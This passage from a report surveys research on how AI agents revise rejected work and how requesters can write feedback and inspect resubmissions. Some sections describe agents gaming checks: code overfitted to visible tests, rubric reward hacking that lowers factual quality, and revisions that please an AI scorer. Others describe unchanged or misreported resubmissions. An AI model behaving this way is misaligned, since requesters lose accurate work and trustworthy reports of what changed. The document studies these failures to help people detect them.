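Yen and colleagues attribute this result to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why its code failed. A programming problem usually states what the function should return, so a capable model that learns from the notice that its code is wrong can trace the code through an example and find the error. On the specialist tasks, a model may not know that a criterion exists, however often it rereads its answer. The bare notice raised the success rate on those tasks by an average of only one point across six models.

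The two weakest models in the table gained little or nothing from the notice, so it helps only if the agent can find the fault.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested the same idea with planted errors, so they knew exactly what each revision had to fix. They had Gemini 3 Flash damage good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The same model and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers. Each extra piece of information in the feedback helped, and it helped the weaker model more. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors with no feedback, 90% when told that a problem existed, 93% when told what the problem was and 96% when told how to fix it. Under the same four conditions, Qwen3-8B fixed 49%, 60%, 66% and 81%.

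For the market report, this suggests that a good agent may need only the comment "one of the sales figures doesn't match its source" to find the swapped digits. The comment "the report is thin" would give it much less guidance on what to look for.

Even very good feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model that had the correct answers wrote the feedback, and the solving models had up to ten tries. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% with detailed feedback and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. Still, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to use clear and accurate feedback. These models are now old, but the next results suggest that newer ones have the same weakness to some degree.

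### What models did with the feedback

Of Yen and colleagues' 842 revisions, 44% met all of the feedback, 34% met some and 22% met none. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the revisions. A second model relabelled a sample of 165 and agreed on 80% of them, with the weakest agreement on the specialist tasks. No person labelled the revisions, so the shares are approximate.

Revisions that met none of the requests almost never passed. The clearest cases were unchanged resubmissions. On the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the failed attempt before them, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted unchanged code. In one task, the prompt left out a function's name and the feedback supplied it. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code twice more, then mentioned the naming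 mismatch in its explanation but kept the old name, and finally returned to its first attempt. A requester can catch unchanged resubmissions by running a file comparison before reading the revision.

Other revisions changed the wrong thing. GPT-5.2, acting as an adviser on side jobs, had instructions to decline off-topic questions but answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it should have declined. Over the next four attempts it kept answering the question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

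Fixing one problem can cause another. In the podcast review, GPT-5.2 went from failing four requirements to failing one, but its last revision fixed that one and broke another, so it never passed. The same thing happens with research reports. It was less common on the coding tasks, where success depends on fewer separate criteria.

Models also differed in how soon they improved. On the specialist tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first revision. Opus 4.7 made only a third of its gain then. It passed 17% of tasks after two attempts, and this rose to 27%, 47% and 50% with further attempts.

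Agents with limited memory may keep a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full text. Yen and colleagues compared the two on 2,520 pairs of runs. Summaries lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on HealthBench, 7.2 on the research tasks and 6.1 on the specialist tasks, and made little difference on instruction-following or code. Perhaps the summaries lost details that a revision needed to preserve. For a report, it is safer to send the full previous version and all earlier feedback with each rejection.

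A company choosing between agents should reject some of their work during the trial and give feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated a requester who picks one of four models after trying each on ten HumanEval Pro tasks. When the requester judged the models by five fresh attempts, the chosen model went on to pass 71% of new tasks with feedback. When the requester judged them by three attempts with feedback, the chosen model passed 97%, and the trial cost $0.81 on average instead of $1.02.

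### Showing the whole list of criteria

The company can also give the agent all the criteria and let it find its own failures. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Thirty-four models answered the problems and then revised their answers up to four times. In self-directed revision, a model got no feedback and decided whether to continue. In guided revision, it was told which items it had failed. The table gives the share of answers that met every item, for five of the models.

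| Model | First answer | After self-directed revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

When models revised without guidance, their overall scores all changed by less than three points, though Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions. With guidance, most of the large models scored above 90%. GPT-5's first answers were among the best, but it finished well behind Opus 4.1, so here too a model's first attempt was a poor predictor of how well it revised.

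In a further test, two models were given the full checklist without being told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, and each gained about 70% as much as it had with guidance. These models could do much of the work once they had the requester's criteria. The bicycle company should therefore put its criteria in the original brief.

Feedback helps less when it leaves out some of the failures. When Lee and colleagues disclosed only half of the checklist items, models fixed the failures they were told about but still struggled with the rest. A manager who names two of a report's four defects shouldn't expect the agent to find the other two.

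These scores probably overstate how well guided revision would do in ordinary office work. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could give away part of the solution, whereas a manager who commissions a market report has no reference answer to work from.

### When the requester cannot say what is wrong

People rarely write feedback as precise as this. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and it was often as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". From interviews with 16 regular users, they identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying what the AI had written. They then built an interface with features to address each barrier, and 20 participants gave better and more frequent feedback with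 it than with ChatGPT's interface.

A requester who can't describe the fault may still recognise a better alternative. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tested ways for agents to learn which plans a user would accept. Two methods that showed the user concrete plans and recorded the reactions scored 15.0 and 12.3. A method based on asking questions scored 5.3, and revision without the user scored 3.5. All four scores are low, and even the reference standard reached only 21.5. Still, a manager who vaguely feels that the regulation section is thin could ask for two half-page outlines of it, choose one and say why. This would probably give the agent more information than another "needs more depth".

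### Improvement beyond the named criteria

In the experiments by Yen and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the best feedback was based on the same criteria used to grade the revision. The results therefore show that models can meet criteria once someone names them, which is what a requester with a complete list needs, but they leave open whether the rest of the work improves.

Code allows a direct test because researchers can hide some of the checks. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests from bug reports and then revise its code until the code passed them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 revisions passed those tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests from the projects' real fixes. Of the 229 first attempts that passed the model's tests without revision, 50 failed the hidden ones. The revised cases were probably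 harder, since the first attempt had already failed on them, so the whole difference can't be attributed to revision.

Vaguer feedback didn't solve the problem. When the model couldn't see the tests used for feedback and learned only whether it had passed, 13 of the 18 revisions that passed those tests still failed the separate hidden tests. When other helpful information was removed too, 8 of 14 failed. Better criteria helped much more. When the model could revise against the real tests, only 13 of the 223 solutions that passed them broke other parts of the program.

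Written work can go wrong in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a small model trained to satisfy rubrics for medical questions. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and overall quality by 1.02.

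The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The bicycle company's list has the same bias, since seven of its ten criteria can be met by including something. But training repeats this pressure over thousands of answers, which makes it much stronger than a few rounds of feedback. Mahmoud and colleagues' result shows which way such criteria can push an agent, though the effect of one rejection may be far smaller.

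There is also some evidence that the benefits of a rubric extend beyond its own criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model revised weak documents over three rounds, either without a rubric or with one learned from experts' comments. On average, documents revised with the learned rubric improved more when scored against a separate reference rubric that the model had not seen. The result is encouraging, but the starting documents were deliberately poor, and the reference rubric was another list of criteria.

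The risk seems real for shallow work in particular, because an agent can add the missing items without doing the missing analysis. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) offers a way to watch for it. A model scored essays and gave feedback over several rounds, while people rated the same essays by the same criteria. If the model's scores rise and the human ratings don't, the revisions are satisfying the scorer and little else. A company could run a small version of this check by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the feedback to read both the original and the revision.

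An AI judge is a poor substitute for that colleague. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed an AI judge pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. The judge preferred the corrected revision in 55% of the pairs with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations, and often favoured stylistic changes instead. The AI's verdicts agreed well with people's when it was asked whether a revision had fixed a particular planted error. So an AI reviewer can check specific repairs one by one, but its general preference for one version is weak evidence that the fault was fixed.

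### Rewriting a vague rejection

Take the thin market report again, with its unnamed Danish rules, unsupported growth forecast and generic recommendation. Suppose the manager's first draft of the rejection is "The report needs more depth, especially on regulation. Please revise and resubmit." A more useful version would be:

> We will use this report to decide whether to order 500 bikes for Denmark next spring, and three parts don't yet support that decision. First, the second paragraph of the regulation section calls the rules favourable but doesn't name any (criterion 9). Identify the rules that affect the design, price or sale of our bikes, including any that count against us, link to the official text of each, and explain what we would have to do to comply. Second, the forecast gives rising demand as the only reason for 8% annual growth (criteria 2 and 9). Show the sales data behind the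 8%, and show how the forecast changes if growth is half that. Third, the recommendation doesn't weigh an alternative or use your findings (criterion 10). Compare entering next spring with waiting a year, using the revised forecast and the rules you found, and change the recommendation if the evidence no longer supports it. The price table and the sections on customers and distribution meet the criteria, so leave them as they are unless one of these corrections affects them. Send a list of your changes with the new version.

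Each item identifies where the defect is, which criterion it fails and what would satisfy that criterion. The message leaves out which rules apply and what to recommend, so the agent still has to do the research. It also sets no quota, such as "at least three regulations", because an agent can meet a quota with irrelevant ones. The agent can use the opening sentence to judge relevance, which it couldn't do with a list of headings.

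When the new version arrives, the manager can check the three items against the message. The manager should also check something the message didn't mention, for example by opening the sources for two figures in the customer section.

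## What agents change, ignore and break when they revise

The revised market report may answer all three of the manager's objections and still be worse than the version it replaces. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues measured how much damage revision does. They tested five research agents, which search the web at length and write long, cited reports: OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. The agents answered 266 questions from three collections, and each question had its own rubric written by experts.

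A model played the requester and sent one of three kinds of feedback. In content feedback, it asked in ordinary language for something that the rubric required and the report lacked. In format feedback, it asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary, that should not change the content. The third kind was only the request "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." A second model scored every version on every criterion, giving 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none.

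### Measuring the damage

The researchers calculated two rates for each revision:

Incorporation rate = (1/|T|) × Σ 1[sᵢ,ₜ = 1], summed over the criteria i in T

Break rate = |{i : sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ > 0 and sᵢ,ₜ < sᵢ,ₜ₋₁}| / |{i : sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ > 0}|

T is the set of criteria the feedback asked for, and sᵢ,ₜ is the score of criterion i in version t. The term in square brackets is 1 if the criterion is now fully covered and 0 if it isn't. For format feedback, the model judged whether the agent had done what it was asked.

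Suppose the cargo bike report fully meets six of its ten criteria, partly meets two and fails two. The manager asks the agent to fix the two failures. The new version fully meets one of those criteria and partly meets the other, so the incorporation rate is 1 out of 2, or 50%. But the price table has lost two of its eight sellers, which lowers that criterion from 1 to 0.5, and the distribution section is missing, which lowers another from 1 to 0. Two of the eight criteria that the report had at least partly met are now worse, a break rate of 25%. With equal weights, the report scores 7 out of 10 both before and after the revision, though a manager who checks only the two requested items will see progress.

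| Agent | Requested content added | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

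Every agent made more than 90% of the requested additions, but each also damaged between 16% and 28% of what it had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. Damage was highest when the feedback requested one specific addition, averaging 31%.

Even feedback on format led to lost content. One requester asked for more varied sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir. The agent varied them but also dropped a paragraph on the company's move from government secrecy to the stock market.

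These losses are probably not grading errors. Two of the researchers checked 30 criteria that the model had marked as met before revision and broken after it, and agreed with about 96% of its verdicts.

### One agent's results in detail

The next table tracks OpenAI's agent on ResearchRubrics, one of the three collections, whose rubrics average about 26 criteria. Coverage is the weighted rubric score. The two middle columns show the claims supported by the cited sources, first as a share of claims with citations and then as a share of all claims.

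| Version | Coverage | Cited claims supported | All claims supported | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 62.3 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 97.9 |
| After a bare request to reflect | 60.8 | 53.3 | 20.4 | 98.9 |
| After content feedback | 55.7 | 53.3 | 22.7 | 92.8 |
| After format feedback | 60.1 | 43.7 | 15.8 | 98.1 |

After content feedback, the agent usually added what the requester wanted, but coverage fell by 6.6 points. The fall is smaller than a break rate near 30% might suggest, presumably because many criteria were still partly covered and the rewrite also covered a few that nobody had mentioned.

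The bottom row is more worrying because it shows that a revision can make sound work shallow while leaving it looking just as finished. After a request about formatting, the report's coverage fell by only 2.2 points and its presentation score stayed at 98, but the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by almost 20 points.

Across all three collections, content feedback cut this agent's supported claims from about 21 per report to 11, while DR Tulu's stayed at about 43. The worst case was Sonar, which returned a report with no citations in 68% of its revisions when asked only to reflect.

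### Further rounds and attempted fixes

Chen and colleagues let the agents continue to a fourth version on 75 of the questions, with one new content request per revision. By the fourth version, the agents were 9 to 26 points behind an ideal agent that would make every requested addition and break nothing. The agents also undid their own repairs. Sonar's second version met 90% of the requests made so far, but its fourth met only 66%, although the earlier feedback was still available to it.

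Asking for several additions at once raised coverage more than asking for one, and it lowered break rates. The manager should therefore send all the objections together.

The researchers also tried two remedies on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan with an instruction not to rewrite anything else. In the other, a separate model with web search made the revision in place of the research agent.

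| Agent | Method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in cited claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Feedback alone | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Feedback alone | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

Both remedies cut the damage to content by roughly half or more. Neither fixed the citations, which got worse with each remedy for OpenAI's agent. Both helped much less with format feedback, where break rates stayed between 12% and 17%.

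All five systems are now old. OpenAI's agent ran on o4-mini and LangChain's mostly on GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers also tried the stronger o3, which still broke 19% of covered criteria after content feedback, but they tested it on only ten questions, too few for a firm number.

### Feedback on the research instead of the report

A missing item can be a symptom of poor research. Suppose the agent wrote the regulation section from news summaries and never opened the law. If the manager listed five missing details, the agent could find them in other news summaries and still not open the law. Sabharwal and colleagues designed feedback that addresses the research itself.

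First, a model graded a report against its rubric. A second model then received the criteria on factual accuracy and on breadth and depth, both met and unmet, along with the grader's explanation of each failure and whether the report had used suitable sources. It grouped all this by topic and compared successes with failures. For example, if a report met a broad criterion on regulation but failed the specific ones, the agent had evidently found the topic but not gone far into it. The second model used this diagnosis to write guidance on two or three themes, such as where to dig deeper and what kind of evidence to look for. It was told not to repeat the criteria, so the agent still had to find the facts.

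One task was to write a graduate-level review of how to detect deepfakes (faked video or audio). The first report covered the right topics but scored 50 out of 100. According to the guidance, it surveyed detection methods without engaging with specific systems, summarised policy without using the legislation, and gave no figures for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. The revision named the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and its compliance date, added the missing figures and scored 79. It also dropped a statistic on harm to women.

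Guidance can't help when the agent can't find the evidence. An agent analyzing the exchange operator CME Group needed quarterly figures from official filings, but its first report used annual figures from other websites. When told to use the filings, the agent found one quarter's cash flow but said another's was unavailable, and every calculation that depended on the missing figure failed. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its table, and the report's score fell from 14 to 10.

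Over 50 tasks, agents improved much more with guidance than by reflecting alone because they gained more criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reflected on its own reports, it gained 199 criteria and lost 198. GPT-4.1 made a net gain of 13 criteria by reflecting and 208 with guidance. Agents lost a similar number of criteria in both conditions, so guidance helped them choose what to add but didn't help them keep the criteria they already met.

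A second round of guidance helped less. GPT-4.1's score fell by 5 points, GPT-4.1-mini's rose by 1 and DeepSeek's rose by 4. The researchers traced this to how much each model kept of its previous report:

| Model | Citations kept | Five-word sequences kept | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54% | 27% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 effectively wrote a new report each time, so it had to meet every criterion again. Three models are too few to prove that rewriting causes the losses, but it would also explain why the edit plans and the separate reviser did less damage to content.

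### Does this suit shallow work better than a list?

Scores for breadth and depth of analysis rose the most, by 16 to 30 points after one round of guidance, compared with 8 to 14 for factual accuracy. But the breadth and depth scores depend on how many topics a report covers as well as how well it analyses them, so some of the gain came from filling gaps in incomplete reports.

Both studies tested LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini, so their results can be roughly compared. After a request for one missing item, the agent's coverage fell by 5 to 12 points and it broke 39% of the criteria it had already covered. After guidance on its research, its score rose by 15 points and it broke 15%. But the studies used different questions and graders, and the guidance drew on all of a report's failures while the request named only one. Since naming more items also worked better in the first study, some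 of the advantage may come from telling the agent more.

The two studies' incorporation rates shouldn't be compared, because they are shares of different things. The figure of over 90% is a share of the items the requester asked for. In the other study, agents with guidance met 35% to 40% of all the criteria they had failed, and the feedback wasn't supposed to restate any of those criteria.

Sabharwal and colleagues left a direct test for later work. Until someone runs it, the sensible choice depends on the defect. If the price table is missing, the manager should ask for it. If the regulation section is thin, the manager can tell the agent to "work from the official texts and explain what each rule would cost us", which gives it a way to find things the manager doesn't know are missing. But a manager who has no full rubric and only senses that the section is thin may misdiagnose what went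 wrong in the research.

### Whether newer models do less damage

Agents do less damage to documents, though early 2026 models still did a good deal. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on files from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. Each edit was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order in a fresh session. Doing both perfectly would restore the original, so any difference was damage. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the original survived.

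| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, and models released since then may do better still. But even the best model in the test lost about 3% of the content in the first two edits, when it should have preserved all of it.

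Models often completed one pair of edits almost perfectly and then lost 10% or more of the document in the next. These large losses accounted for about 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting sections or table rows will therefore catch less of the damage as models improve. Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), but only 60% in documents ten times as long.

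This test was deliberately hard, because the edits restructured whole files and nobody checked the work in between. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can limit such damage with verification steps and specialised tools. In the experiment, simple tools for running code and editing files made the results slightly worse.

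Python files were the exception, with less than 1% damage on average. But rearranging code intact is easier than adding to it without breaking what it already does. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs and then extend them in stages. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed all of a stage's new tests 28.1% of the time, and 14.8% of the time when the tests from earlier stages also had to pass. Some of those older tests had probably failed from the start, so new damage doesn't account for the whole gap.

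Other tests isolate new damage more clearly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled chains of requests for changes to the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was carrying out the request but breaking something else, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. When an existing test broke, 89% of the time it belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that most models avoided breaking any passing test in fewer than a quarter of long series of changes. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

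None of this is quite the same as revising a rejected report. Newer models clearly preserve documents better than those of 2024 and 2025, but the results don't justify assuming that a resubmission is intact outside the requested changes.

### Inspecting the whole resubmission

Suppose the cargo bike report already met eight criteria and the agent's break rate is 10%, about what the best remedy achieved. If each criterion were at risk independently, the chance that all eight survived a revision would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. At a break rate of 30%, it would be 6%. In practice losses probably cluster, so fewer reports would be damaged, but each of those would lose more criteria.

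The second inspection therefore has to cover the whole deliverable, though the manager needn't reread every word with equal care. If the manager can confirm that a passage hasn't changed, the first inspection of it still counts, unless a change elsewhere affects it.

A file comparison, which marks every difference between two versions, can establish this in seconds, but it is only useful if the agent edits the existing report. If the agent rewrites the report from scratch, as GPT-4.1 did, the comparison will mark nearly everything and the manager will have to read the whole report again. The manager therefore needs to prevent a full rewrite before the revision starts.

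Telling a model to preserve the original helps, at least with code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. One bug needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes by about a third on average, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale based on the share of code changed. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points. Experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, and where they had a preference, they nearly always found the one with fewer unnecessary changes easier to review.

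### Restricting edits to named passages

Software can enforce the restriction instead of relying on the agent. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for AI-drafted papers that confines each edit to a marked passage, runs automatic checks on the result and restores the last good version if a check fails. When the facts had to stay fixed, readers preferred the version with confined edits in all 16 pairs of short papers, although both methods had repaired the original defect. The test was small and used a single model, but a requester can apply the basic method by hand, keeping the old report and pasting in only the corrected sections.

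The pasted sections may no longer fit the rest. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing long documents, includes 200 test cases in which a change in one place requires changes elsewhere. For example, a new figure caption affects every paragraph that refers to the figure. Similarly, if the agent halves the growth forecast for cargo bikes, the recommendation and the summary may have to change too. In the rejection, the manager allowed the agent to change other sections where a correction affected them. Asking the agent to give a reason for each of those changes would also help.

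### Comparing meanings and rechecking old criteria

A file comparison shows that a sentence changed but not whether the change matters. An AI reviewer can help judge that if it has the right instructions. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the original.

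When nothing else had changed, the models wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the altered passages. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, they approved between 23% and 79%, although the altered sentence was the same. One model noticed a shift from "often" to "always", called it minor and approved the passage. A short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and causes reduced wrong approvals to between 0% and 24%, and three of the four models approved at most one passage. The models were fairly small, and the study didn't test whether the checklist also makes them reject harmless rewording. The results are still a reason to prefer local edits, since rewording the surrounding sentences made wrong approvals much more common.

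The manager also needs to check the work against the old criteria again. In software this takes little effort, because the tests from earlier requests can run again automatically. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) recommends that agents run them before declaring a task finished, while any damage is still easy to repair. In that study, when the earlier tests still passed, code written by agents was as good a basis for further work as the developers' own.

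A report has no such tests, but the manager can prepare for a second inspection during the first. The manager notes beside each criterion where the report meets it and which figures and sources matter. After the revision, the manager checks all ten criteria and every earlier request again, and reopens the links because citations were the part the remedies failed to protect. A script can list every number and link in the old version that is missing from the new one.

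The manager rejected the work and asked the agent to list its changes. The list helps the manager understand deliberate edits, but the manager should check it against the file comparison, because an agent that drops a source by accident is unlikely to report it.

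## An experiment with expert feedback on real freelance jobs

In most of the revision experiments so far, a language model played the requester. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave that role to experienced freelancers and took its tasks from jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork. The researchers all work for Upwork, which publishes the results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index. The company makes its money by connecting clients with freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need freelancers.

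The 322 jobs come from eight fields, including translation, accounting and engineering. The researchers chose simple jobs with a fixed price and a single delivery. According to Upwork, 90% of them had budgets between $10 and $200. Rabinovich (2025) writes in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that jobs this simple account for less than 6% of the value of work on the platform. Rabinovich is Upwork's chief technology officer and one of the UpBench researchers.

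For each job, a freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A job counts as complete only if the deliverable passes every critical and important criterion.

The three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with identical instructions and tools. They could read attachments and save files but couldn't search the web, which made some jobs close to impossible. One client wanted names, email addresses and LinkedIn profiles for marketing staff at American app companies. The agent failed that job both on its own and with an expert's guidance, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. An expert can point out that an email address is missing, but the agent still can't look it up without web access.

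### The procedure

The experiment followed these steps:

1. The agent receives the job and its full list of criteria, and submits a deliverable.
2. A freelancer marks each criterion as passed or failed, or skips it if it doesn't apply or they lack the skill to judge it, and gives written feedback.
3. If the job fails, the agent receives the job, the criteria, its last submission and the feedback on it, and submits a revision.
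4. The freelancer grades the revision against all the criteria.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the job passes or reaches a limit on rounds or reviewing costs. The loop can also stop early if a revision scores no higher than the version before it.

Nearly all the published results cover a single revision.

The agents had all the criteria from the first step, so the feedback could add only which ones they had failed and why. Lee and colleagues found that models can fix many of their own failures once they have the full checklist. UpBench may therefore understate how much feedback helps when a requester's brief leaves out some of the criteria.

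### Completion before and after one round

Yi and colleagues count the repair rate by job and call it the rescue rate.

| Agent | Complete at first | Complete after one round | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 19.0% |

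These percentages mean that Claude repaired 37 of the 159 jobs it retried, Gemini 40 of 222 and GPT-5 45 of 237. Each agent also had between 22 and 36 failed jobs that it never retried. Retrying them might have made the completion rates after feedback a little higher.

Upwork (2025) announced that working with people had increased completion rates "by up to 70%". That figure is the relative gain for GPT-5, which completed 63 jobs alone and 45 more after feedback, a 71% increase. As a share of all 322 jobs, the gain is 14 percentage points. The same number of extra jobs produces a larger relative gain for an agent that completed fewer jobs alone. Claude completed the most jobs both before and after feedback but has the smallest relative gain, while an agent that went from one completed job to two would have a relative gain of 100%.

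The number is also easy to misread as the share of jobs completed. The best agent completed 51% of the jobs, but the technology news site VentureBeat wrote in a heading that 20 minutes of feedback "boosted AI completion rates up to 70%", which sounds as if agents completed 70% of them.

VentureBeat reports that each review took 20 minutes on average. This fits the instructions to the freelancers, who had to write criteria that someone could check in one or two minutes each. People Managing People reports 14.5 minutes for runs with human guidance and 3.6 minutes for runs without it. If the 20-minute average is right, the 14.5 minutes probably covers only the agent's working time.

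Many of the failed jobs were far from complete. Averaged over all jobs, the share of criteria passed rose by 6 to 9 percentage points after feedback. Among the retried jobs alone, it rose by roughly 40% to 70% of its starting value. Both figures can be correct only if the retried submissions had originally passed fewer than half of their criteria on average.

Claude also received a second round of feedback on some jobs. The researchers fitted a curve to its completion rates after one, two and three attempts, and the curve levels off at 57%. They warn against relying on it, since a curve with three adjustable values can fit three points in many ways.

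### Results by type of job

Each cell shows the completion rate before and after one round of feedback. The job counts for software and admin support are worked out from the percentages and the total.

| Field | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science | 14 | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
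| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
| Writing | 43 | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Admin support | 33 | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

The most impressive jump is Claude's rise from 64% to 93% in data science, which reflects four more completed jobs. With only 14 jobs in the field, a measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 84%. In translation, GPT-5's completion rate doubled because it completed two jobs instead of one.

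In the table, Gemini and GPT-5 both gained more from feedback in engineering than in writing, translation or marketing, while Claude gained less in engineering than in any other field. These results don't support VentureBeat's report that agents responded particularly well to feedback on creative work like this. With three agents and several tiny categories, there is too little data to advise a requester on which kinds of work benefit most from feedback.

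The figures by field also don't match the overall results. For Claude's first attempts, they average about 43% when weighted by the number of jobs, but the reported overall figure is 39.8%. The two sets of figures probably cover slightly different submissions.

### How much a second chance could explain

The main weakness of the experiment is that no agent retried its failed jobs without feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the benefit of the feedback from the benefit of another attempt.

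If the feedback were worthless, each retry were simply a fresh attempt, and every job were equally hard, GPT-5 would pass 19.6% of its retries, the same as its first-pass rate. In the published results, it passed 19.0% with feedback. Gemini passed 18.0% of its retries, compared with a first-pass rate of 19.9%, and Claude passed 23.3%, compared with 39.8%.

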